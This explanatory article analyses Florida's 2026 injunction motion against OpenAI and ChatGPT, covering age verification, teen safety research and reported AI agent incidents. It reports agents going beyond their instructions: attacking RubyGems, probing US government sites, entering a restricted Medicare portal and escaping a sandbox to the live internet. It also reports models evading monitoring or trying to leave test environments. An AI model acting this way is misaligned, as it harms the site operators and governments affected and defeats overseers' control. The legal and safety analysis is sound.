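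The clearest harm was that RubyGems stopped accepting new users for about four days (Slashdot, *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign*, 2026). The goal seems to have been mundane, since many of the packages collected public data from UK government websites, presumably for a research task (Willison, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026).

A member of the RubyGems security team had reported the attack on 12 May without naming a culprit. Kitts and his co-authors worked from the public packages and had no access to OpenAI's internal records, so their attribution to OpenAI is an inference. Many packages contained the letters "oai", and the code looked machine-written. Willison gives most weight to a third clue, that the agents fetched similar files in similar ways to agents that had misused some abandoned wikis. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents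 were its own. This is good circumstantial evidence, but a judge would learn much more from OpenAI's logs.

The researchers say OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. The timeline OpenAI published in August starts on 12 May, the day after the upload, and covers only its own systems and Hugging Face's. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its records or found it and kept quiet. The state could use the first possibility to suggest that OpenAI cannot keep track of its agents, or the second to support its argument that the company hides safety problems from the public.

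### US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Little damage has been reported so far. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that agents at the Department of Education found access keys meant for software developers but gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, agents took public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

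OpenAI warned the agencies. The SEC said "no nonpublic information was accessed", and the Department of Education found no sign of an effect on its website or databases.

The motion refers to attempted hacks, a stronger description than most of this evidence supports. The description does fit a separate finding by Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that finding when Condon wrote. Axios also reported attempts to hack government sites, but it cited the company, unnamed sources and other news outlets together, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI had admitted, and the state needs better evidence for this incident more than for the other three.

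### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its statistics portal lets anyone download figures about health programmes. An OpenAI research model entered restricted parts of the portal on 18 June while working on a question about the cost of public healthcare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

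The two sides disagree about what the model did there. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese, who called the incident a "hack", says it also wrote files to an internal government server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Writing files would be more serious than reading them because the model would have changed a government system. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

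The delay is easier to establish than the damage. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal. Albanese told the public on 24 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found evidence of government delays in officials' emails and texts.

All four incidents mainly affected companies, volunteers and governments, whereas FDUTPA protects consumers. Another disclosure from the same week is closer to the state's case because it involves consumers. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users onto the internet, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). The leak is not among the incidents that Stan lists from the motion.

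### Tens of thousands of incidents

Two days before Florida filed its motion, Mills reported that OpenAI, its closest rival Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude) and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The motion cites this report as well.

The figure covers any case in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as getting past safety limits, leaving a closed test environment, hijacking a website or trying to avoid monitoring. It includes failed attempts, and events in internal tests as well as in the real world. In some of the tests, staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

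The number of incidents also depends on how many tests the companies run. Mills's sources put that at hundreds of thousands or more. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. A company that tested more thoroughly would record more incidents, so a high count does not by itself mean that its models are more dangerous.

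The report still gives the state some support, because it suggests that the four incidents in the motion are not isolated, and Mills's sources expected the total to grow. But those sources are unnamed, and the report does not separate OpenAI's incidents from Anthropic's. A judge deciding whether to restrict OpenAI would need to know how many of the incidents were OpenAI's, how many happened outside a test, and how many hurt someone.

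### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The two weeks had already ended by the announcement, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Other research continued, some only after staff moved it to more secure systems.

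OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face breach and the abilities of a coming model called Astra. Under its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company had committed to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause partly followed from that policy, because OpenAI thought in August that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

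The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web during a training run reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It announced this on 25 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

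OpenAI's monitoring was much faster this time. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models kept running throughout.

IANS reported that the pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had fixed the weakness in its network restrictions and had tested its systems further. When Florida filed its motion on 28 September, OpenAI had already halted some of the work the state wanted a judge to restrict, but the company alone would decide when to resume it.

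### What Altman and OpenAI said about slowing down

"Pacing" became the industry's word for slowing AI development without stopping it. In late July, when workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Altman said he supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. At the time of the August announcement, he wrote on X that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

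In September the company began asking for government limits. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), called for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments, for the few companies that build the most capable models. It also called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". Lehane said OpenAI would support state legislation until Congress acted, and he endorsed four California bills, including one to set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks and another to require age checks and parental controls for companion chatbots. He also promised that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on any system it could not make safe enough.

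In the next few days, Altman told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other developers, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 12 September he backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". Amodei had asked the federal government for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown.

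Altman posted his most detailed statement on X late on 13 September. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" (the most advanced models) and said OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). But he did not think the company needed to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. He accepted that a greater focus on safety would have downsides but said it would be worth it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported.

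In the same statement, Altman admitted that the industry's earlier safety policies had concentrated on releasing finished models and had not covered development, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI responded by writing safety cases before large training runs. A week later, the agent that reached the live internet showed that one safety case was wrong.

A federal framework was unlikely to arrive soon. President Trump responded that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a "Trojan horse". After announcing the September pause, OpenAI told Axios that it expected to pause again as AI advanced.

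Florida treats these statements as support for its motion, but they concern several kinds of limits. The table compares them with the order Florida wants.

| Limit on development | Who would have to comply | Who would decide when it ends | OpenAI's public position by 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | Had announced two and expected more |
| Shared industry standards | Developers that join | The developers together | In favour |
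| Federal law | All developers of the most capable models | Congress and regulators | In favour, including independent assessment |
| State law | Every company the law covers | The state's legislature | In favour of selected bills |
| Florida's temporary injunction | OpenAI and Altman | A judge | No statement of support |

Altman and Lehane asked for rules that would also apply to OpenAI's rivals, or described steps that OpenAI would control. Neither agreed to let a court restrict OpenAI alone. Such an order would have commercial consequences, because it would leave Anthropic, which said in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, free to continue.

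Still, the statements make some of OpenAI's possible objections harder to argue. The company would have difficulty arguing that slowing down is impossible, since it has already done so, or that outside assessment is unreasonable, since it has asked for it. Altman's remark about not waiting for legislation also weakens any claim that OpenAI can act only if its competitors do the same.

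## The motion of 28 September 2026

Florida used those statements against OpenAI when it filed its motion on Monday, 28 September. In a video on X that day, Uthmeier suggested a way for Altman to show that his calls for a slowdown were sincere: "he can join our ask to the court". Walker and Lotz reported that if Altman would not, the state wanted the court to "do what OpenAI will not do for itself: protect Florida families".

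Some coverage made the filing sound more urgent than it was. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) used the word "emergency", as did Axios before issuing a correction. The state titled its filing "Motion for Temporary Injunction", according to Digital Policy Alert. Florida judges can grant a temporary injunction without notice to the other side, but only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could respond. By filing an ordinary motion, the state accepted that OpenAI would have a chance to answer first.

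### What Florida asked for

Together, reporters' accounts of the motion describe six requests. The fullest lists come from Stan and from Rohrer, who covered the filing for the News Service of Florida in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (2026). Both mostly paraphrase the motion, so Florida's proposed order may be narrower or broader than the table suggests.

| Request | What OpenAI would have to do | Where it would apply |
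|---|---|---|
| Keep minors off ChatGPT | Shut out everyone under 18 | Florida |
| Stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Get a parent's consent first, or not collect the data | No limit reported, but OpenAI could confine the change to Florida |
| Stop "falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate, or reliable" | Change its advertisements and web pages | No limit reported, and hard to confine to one state online |
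| Stop giving ChatGPT human attributes, including first-person language | Change how the chatbot talks | No limit reported, but OpenAI could confine the change to Florida |
| Stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Remove features and habits of speech that invite another message | No limit reported, but OpenAI could confine the change to Florida |
| Stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails | Have outside safeguards in place before building another model | No limit reported, and the effect would be worldwide |

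Stan mentions Florida only in connection with the ban on minors, but the state probably intends most of the order to apply only in Florida. In its June complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asked for an end to the alleged practices in Florida, and Sutton describes the whole motion as an attempt to restrict how OpenAI runs ChatGPT there. OpenAI could meet most of the requests by treating Florida accounts differently, much as some websites now check ages only in states that require it. But it cannot train a model differently for Florida, so if it had to stop a training run in another state, users in other states and countries would go without the new model too.

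Reporters also describe the condition on new models differently. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without "third-party guardrails". Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, mentions only "additional safety measures", which OpenAI could presumably add by itself. In his video, Uthmeier demanded "independent safety guardrails", which supports the stricter reading. The ban is conditional under either reading, so headlines about a "halt" to development overstate the request. But development would stop until OpenAI found outside safeguards that satisfied the court.

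The request about children's data is the most modest of the six. COPPA already requires parental consent for children under 13, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that complying is a hardship, and an order that matched the federal rules would be unlikely to conflict with them. The request would be unnecessary if nobody under 18 could use ChatGPT, so it makes more sense as a fallback that a judge could grant after refusing the wider ban. The order would have to state what OpenAI must do to find out whether a user is a child, because the company cannot ask for a parent's consent without knowing this.

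The advertising request has the firmest basis in FDUTPA, but it is hard to turn into a workable order. In his video, Uthmeier described it more broadly than the state does in the motion: he wanted "no more calling this product safe, accurate or reliable", whereas Rohrer quotes the filing as attacking false advertising. An order against false advertising would mostly repeat the statute, and courts often refuse to issue orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law, because the defendant doesn't learn what to change. A ban on the word "safe" would be clear, but it could also stop OpenAI from making true statements, such as that a new version gives dangerous medical advice less often than the old one. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising, so a judge would have a stronger legal basis for forbidding particular claims the state had shown to be misleading, such as the assurance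 that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The judge could also require a warning next to such claims.

Rohrer describes the request about long conversations as a ban on "soliciting engagement". ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do something more, and the state can argue that such offers keep people talking after they have what they came for. But a good tutor also asks questions, and a chatbot that never asked any would misunderstand people more often. The judge would need a way to distinguish useful questions from those meant to hold the user's attention. OpenAI's internal records might help, for instance if they showed that staff had tested different endings and kept those that produced the longest conversations. OpenAI could reply that it has little reason to do this to subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee while every extra message uses more of the company's computing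 power. That reply is weaker for free users, whom OpenAI wants to turn into subscribers, and it does not answer the state's claim that longer conversations provide training data.

### The state's case on the four-part test

Under *Bilotti* the state has to show only that it is likely to succeed, but it has good reasons to argue the other three parts of the ordinary test too. The Sixth District might not follow *Bilotti*, and a judge is more likely to grant an unusual order if the danger seems serious. The passages that reporters have quoted bear on most parts of the test, though not in order.

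**Likely success.** The state alleges that OpenAI violates COPPA by collecting children's data without parental consent and that it lacks adequate measures to keep minors off ChatGPT. It also repeats its June claim that OpenAI misrepresents the product's safety and accuracy. According to Walker and Lotz, the state's evidence about minors includes the reaction of researchers who had tested ChatGPT, "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails". Imran Ahmed, head of the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, described that reaction to the Associated Press in August 2025, after his researchers had posed as 13-year-olds. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month and age prediction later, so the remark is poor evidence of how ChatGPT treats teenagers now. FDUTPA allows an injunction based on a past violation, but a judge deciding what OpenAI must change will want newer tests.

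The legal basis for including the agent incidents is less obvious because few of them affected consumers, but they probably fit best in the deception claim. If OpenAI told the public that it developed AI safely while its agents were breaking into other companies' servers, sometimes without its knowledge, the state can argue that the assurance was false. OpenAI would answer that its advertisements were about ChatGPT and that the incidents involved research models under test. The state would then need to find a public statement about how OpenAI develops its models and show that consumers relied on it or reasonably could have.

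**Irreparable harm.** The state describes two dangers. One is the harm to users and their victims that it alleged in June, including suicides and the FSU shooting. The other is human extinction. According to Rohrer, the state writes that OpenAI and Altman themselves concede that their service "poses an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind".

In that sentence, the state overstates what they have conceded. In 2023 Altman signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement concerned AI in general, and its signers were mainly worried about systems more powerful than any then in use. The state's sentence is about a "service", which in this lawsuit means ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people have used it for years. A concession about future models gives some support to the request about new models, but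 not to the requests about first-person language or children's data.

The state's better evidence comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Rohrer quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" if AI capabilities accelerate quickly. Christiano also said he did not think OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". The foundation is a defendant, and Florida's evidence rules let a party use statements that an opponent's representatives make about their work. OpenAI could argue that Christiano was giving a personal opinion, but a judge would probably find it hard to ignore a warning from someone whose board oversees the company's safety.

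The state also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned in September that AI could escape human control: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Rohrer calls Coxon a former OpenAI researcher, but he had just resigned from Anthropic, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that month. Coxon therefore could not make an admission on OpenAI's behalf, and the state would have to offer him as an expert or rely on FDUTPA's looser hearsay rule.

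A harm to all of humanity would plainly be irreparable. It is harder to show that the harm is likely enough, because Florida courts generally do not count an injury as irreparable if it is doubtful or depends on events that may never happen. Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk", but did not claim that a catastrophe would probably occur before trial. The state could respond that the worse a harm is, the less probable it needs to be, which is a sensible way to reason and is how people think about nuclear reactors and dams. But judges developed the test for disputes over things like trade secrets and demolished buildings, and a trial judge may hesitate to restrict a company's research because of a danger whose probability experts cannot reliably estimate. Under *Bilotti*, the judge would not have to decide whether the harm is likely enough.

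Reporters have not quoted the state's argument that damages would not be enough, and its strength varies a great deal from one request to another. Damages cannot bring back a teenager who has died, and a court can order OpenAI to delete a child's chats but may not be able to remove what a model has already learned from them. The argument is weaker for misleading advertising, since someone who paid for a ChatGPT subscription because of a false claim can get the money back. The state would therefore have to connect the advertising to physical danger, for instance by showing that parents let their children use ChatGPT because OpenAI called it safe.

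### "Tie them to the mast"

To argue that an injunction would serve the public interest, the state relies on OpenAI's own calls for limits. According to Stan, the state says the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" and calls its request for an injunction rare because "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it".

The image comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Florida's Sirens are presumably the profits and prestige of building the best model first. By this analogy, OpenAI knew the temptation was coming and asked to be restrained, so the court should disregard the company if it now objects.

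The comparison to Odysseus has some merit. A company can sincerely want limits and still be unable to hold back alone while its rivals race ahead, which is roughly how AI executives explain their calls for regulation. But Odysseus also had his sailors block their ears with wax, so that nobody on the ship could follow the song, whereas the order Florida seeks would not restrict OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI's spokesperson responded on the day of the filing that policies should cover the whole industry.

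"Endorsed it" also overstates OpenAI's support for the content of the order. OpenAI's calls for independent assessment are close to the request about new models, but the age checks and parental controls it supports are much less restrictive than barring all minors from ChatGPT. Neither Altman nor Lehane said anything in September that supported banning first-person language or follow-up questions.

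Even a full endorsement of regulation would not be consent to an injunction. Parties to a lawsuit can ask the judge to approve an order they have both agreed on, but by inviting Altman to "join our ask", Uthmeier more or less acknowledged that Altman had not agreed to one. Courts sometimes prevent a party from reversing its position, but that rule mostly applies to positions the party took in earlier litigation and would be unlikely to cover posts on X.

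Nor do the statements show that OpenAI broke the law, since a company can call for stricter rules without having broken the existing ones. Uthmeier goes further and says OpenAI has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI has admitted to specific failures, some of them serious. But Altman said the company could slow down without waiting for a law, which implies that he thinks it can regulate itself to some extent. The state can argue that the failures prove him wrong, but that is an inference that OpenAI has not conceded.

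The mast argument does help the state show that an injunction is in the public interest, because OpenAI has asked for outside review. But *Bilotti* lets the state skip that part of the test, so the argument may matter very little legally. It would mainly matter if the judge applies the full test, or grants an injunction and has to decide how far it should go.

OpenAI's warnings might be more useful to the state as evidence of deception. A company that assures parents its product is safe while telling governments its technology could be catastrophic appears to be giving two audiences different messages. This would also explain why Uthmeier's video began with "Stop calling it safe". OpenAI's best answer is that a chatbot can be reasonably safe for homework while a future model is dangerous in the wrong hands. That distinction is fair, but OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that ordinary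 parents understand it.

A court also has a practical reason not to treat public warnings about AI as agreement to restrictions. If it did, lawyers at every AI company would tell executives to stop giving them, and lawmakers and the public would know less about the risks. Using the warnings as evidence of what OpenAI knew carries some of the same danger, but courts do this routinely with car makers and drug companies, and it does not require the judge to treat the warnings as consent.

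### How urgent the request was

OpenAI can point out that Florida waited 119 days after suing before it asked for a temporary injunction. Judges often take such a delay as a sign that the request is not urgent. Much of the delay, however, came from the dispute over which court should hear the lawsuit.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Could the Highlands court have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 2 July | 31 days | Yes |
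| 2 July to 10 September | 70 days | No, the case was in federal court |
| 10 September to 28 September | 18 days | Yes |

The second period ends with Mealey's report of the order returning the case, so the true figure may be slightly lower. According to WQCS, the state asked the federal court to send the case back eight days after OpenAI moved it there, so the state can reasonably blame OpenAI for most of those ten weeks. The 18 days in September were also not a long time to prepare a motion of this size.

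The state's delay in June is harder to explain. The state already knew, or alleged that it knew, that children were using ChatGPT without age checks, that the chatbot spoke as if it had feelings, and that OpenAI advertised it as safe. It could have filed a motion with its complaint. OpenAI will ask why the state waited a month if those practices were endangering children every day.

The request about new models does not have this problem, because nearly all the evidence for it emerged after June. But it is also the request that fits FDUTPA least well. The requests with a better basis in consumer law rest largely on facts the state already had by 1 June.

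OpenAI's September pause was still in force when the state filed, so the company could argue that there was nothing for a court to stop. But courts are wary of defendants who voluntarily suspend a practice when they face legal action, because they can resume it once the court is no longer involved. The state could also argue that its order would keep things as they were on 28 September, with training stopped until someone other than OpenAI agreed that it was safe to continue. On that argument, the order would serve the traditional purpose of a temporary injunction, which is to preserve the existing situation until trial.

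Delay matters most to the question of irreparable harm, so a judge who followed *Bilotti* would also have less reason to hold delay against the state. The delay would still influence how much the judge was willing to order before trial.

### The California order in *Doe v. OpenAI*

In April 2026, before Florida filed its motion, a California court issued a pretrial order in *Doe v. OpenAI* requiring OpenAI to keep one user's ChatGPT account locked. The order does not bind Florida courts, but it weakens any argument that courts cannot control access to ChatGPT while a lawsuit is pending.

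The California order concerned one user, so the judge could examine the facts about that person and decide whether restoring the account would be dangerous. OpenAI knew which account to lock, could do so easily, and could prove that it had. If the judge was wrong, one user would have temporarily lost access to ChatGPT.

Florida wants a judge to set general rules for a product with millions of users in the state, most of whom have nothing to do with the deaths and crimes in the complaint. Several of the rules would depend on terms that someone would first have to define, such as "human" attributes and "independent" guardrails. An error would do serious harm to students and workers as well as to OpenAI. The judge would be doing what a legislature or a regulator normally does, with less time and less technical help. FDUTPA gives courts broad powers over unfair business practices, so these problems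 do not rule out the order, but they make *Doe* a weak precedent for most of what Florida wants.

The ban on minors is most similar to the California order, because OpenAI could comply by closing accounts. But OpenAI would first have to work out which of its users are under 18, whereas in the California case it already knew whose account to lock.

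## The request to keep minors off ChatGPT

Two of Florida's six requests concern young people: the ban on minors and the limit on collecting data from children under 13.

Reports differ on the wording of the requested ban, and the difference would matter in a court order. Stan reports that the state wants minors barred from using ChatGPT, while Law360 reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from offering it to them. OpenAI could obey an order against offering the service by refusing sign-ups and closing accounts it had reason to think belonged to minors. An order barring all use by minors would be much harsher, because OpenAI could be in breach whenever a 16-year-old used ChatGPT on a parent's phone.

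| Age | OpenAI's rules in September 2026 | What Florida wants |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No use of ChatGPT | No data collection without parental consent and other safeguards, plus the general ban on minors |
| 13 to 17 | Use with a parent's permission, in a restricted version | No use, even with a parent's permission |
| 18 and over | Full use | No change, though adults might have to prove their age |

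OpenAI's minimum age is 13, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is rolling out age-appropriate features for teens*. The request about under-13s is looser on paper than the company's own rule, since it would let a young child use ChatGPT with a parent's consent. The real dispute is about enforcement, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's complaint cites a 2026 study that found that 20% of preteens, and 9% of children aged eight and nine, use AI chatbots.

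OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT, and the state wants the court to bar them. FDUTPA is an awkward basis for a ban, because the usual remedy for a misleading assurance to parents is to correct the assurance. To justify a ban, the state probably needs its unfairness claim, which requires showing that ChatGPT injures teenagers in ways that neither they nor their parents can reasonably avoid.

### OpenAI's safeguards in late 2026

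OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025 and began using age prediction widely in January 2026. On 18 August 2026, six weeks before the motion, it combined these measures with new ones in a version for ages 13 to 17, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

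The software uses the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old the account is, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. It can override the date of birth a user entered at sign-up. An adult it mistakes for a minor can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or government ID. In June, OpenAI told Benzinga that it also puts users in the more protective version when it is unsure of their age.

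The teen version restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. ChatGPT can switch to guiding questions if a teenager seems to want a quick homework answer, and families can set "Study Hours" during which it does so by default, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI's rules for these accounts also forbid romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

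Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, turn off voice and image features, and stop OpenAI from training models on the conversations. They receive an alert in some high-risk situations, such as signs of self-harm, but they cannot read the chats. OpenAI does not require the link, as the state complained in June, so a teenager whose parents know nothing about ChatGPT has only the automatic protections.

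The Wall Street Journal reported earlier in 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction software had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Sherwood News. OpenAI did not publish that figure itself. The company was then planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, which it later postponed. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, according to The Decoder. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, the software would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI may have improved the software since, but its help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

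There is no comparable figure for adults wrongly classed as minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who were stuck in the teen version and felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. A judge considering a ban would need both error rates, and only OpenAI can readily supply them.

Families have a harder time fixing the opposite mistake, when ChatGPT starts treating a teenager's account as an adult's. Parents cannot correct the age themselves, according to another OpenAI help page. They have to persuade the teenager to verify their age, and a 16-year-old who has just gained the adult version has little reason to do so.

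There is little independent evidence on how well the protections work. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the parental controls with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025. It found weak age checks, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). The test predates both age prediction's wide release and the teen version, so it gives a judge little evidence about ChatGPT as it was in September. OpenAI has begun publishing its own tests of how its models answer under-18s on subjects such as self-harm. Those tests don't measure how many minors never reach the protected version, which a court would also want to know.

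### How OpenAI could exclude minors

OpenAI already has most of the tools it would need to enforce a ban on minors. It could rely on users' stated ages, its own age estimates, or proof of age.

Asking for a date of birth barely affects adults' privacy, but it stops only children who answer truthfully. A 15-year-old who gives their true age now gets a restricted version of ChatGPT. Under a ban they would get no access, so many more teenagers would claim to be 18 and the check would work less well than it does today.

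Age prediction catches some minors who lie about their age, but it requires OpenAI to study the behaviour of all its users, including adults. It also needs account history, which people who use the free version without signing in do not have. OpenAI would therefore have to require every Floridian to sign in, or minors could easily get around the ban by using ChatGPT without an account.

Checking identity documents is the most accurate way to verify age. Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the result and age information such as a date of birth. Still, someone has to hold the images for a while. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Requiring documents also excludes adults who do not have one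 to hand. Face scans avoid that problem but are imprecise near the age limit. In tests published in 2024 by the US standards agency NIST, even the best age-estimation software was wrong by about three years on average, too much to separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

To illustrate how mistakes add up, suppose Florida had 1,000,000 ChatGPT accounts, minors held 10% of them, and the age-prediction software caught 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults. These figures are hypothetical and do not come from OpenAI.

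| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 90,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Still open | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |

A third of the people blocked would be adults, even though the software was right about 95% of adults, because there are nine times as many adults as minors. At the 12% miss rate that the Wall Street Journal reported, 12,000 minors would get through instead of 10,000.

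OpenAI could catch more minors by setting the software to flag more users, but this would also block more adults. A setting that caught 98% of minors but flagged 15% of adults would miss 2,000 minors and block 135,000 adults. Verification would let most of the adults back in. But if one in five of the 45,000 adults blocked in the first case refused or could not complete the check, 9,000 would lose access to ChatGPT. Checking everyone's documents at the start would reduce the errors further, but OpenAI would have to ask 900,000 adults for proof of age to identify 100,000 minors.

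The same error rate would do more harm under a ban than under OpenAI's present system. An adult mistaken for a minor can still draft a letter or ask about a tax form in the teen version, but under a ban could not use ChatGPT at all until a check confirmed their age. The order Florida wants would also require OpenAI to work out who is in the state, usually from an internet address, which a teenager can disguise with a cheap app. A ban is still possible because courts do not expect perfect compliance, but the court would have to specify what level of error is acceptable, or at least which checks are enough.

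### The evidence on teenagers and chatbots

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and reported in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* that 64% used chatbots, with about three in ten doing so every day. ChatGPT was by far the most used, at 59%, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini. Pew's follow-up, *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. A ban would therefore mostly stop minors from using ChatGPT for searches and schoolwork, although much of the danger comes from the less common use for emotional support.

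The complaint cites more alarming figures from a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers about AI companions, meaning chatbots used as digital friends or characters. The survey, by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% had used AI companions at least once and 33% had chosen to discuss something serious with AI instead of a person. TechRepublic points out that the 33% figure does not measure ChatGPT use. The complaint also leaves out that four in five of the companion users said they spent more time with real friends than with the companions.

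The complaint also cites a Florida Atlantic University survey of teenagers who use chatbots. About 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured, 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm, and 13% said they had been exposed to suicidal messages. These percentages are large for harms this serious, but they rest on teenagers' own descriptions and cover many chatbots, so they do not show how often ChatGPT was responsible or what it wrote.

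Researchers who pose as teenagers can see exactly what the chatbot writes. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose reaction to ChatGPT the state quotes in its motion, repeatedly sent OpenAI's model 60 risky prompts about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. It classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. The group used OpenAI's service for software developers, so the protections on a teenager's account did not apply, and OpenAI has since changed both the models and the protections. The result is good evidence of what a teenager without those protections could have seen in 2025, including one whose account the software now mistakes for an adult's.

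The psychiatrist Andrew Clark (2025) took a similar approach in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*. He played three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked ten chatbots to support two bad ideas. The chatbots did so in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%. The complaint reports that chatbots supported a depressed teenager who wanted to stay in her room for a month "90% of the time", which means nine of the ten agreed. Most of the ten were companion or therapy chatbots, so the figure does not show how often ChatGPT would agree.

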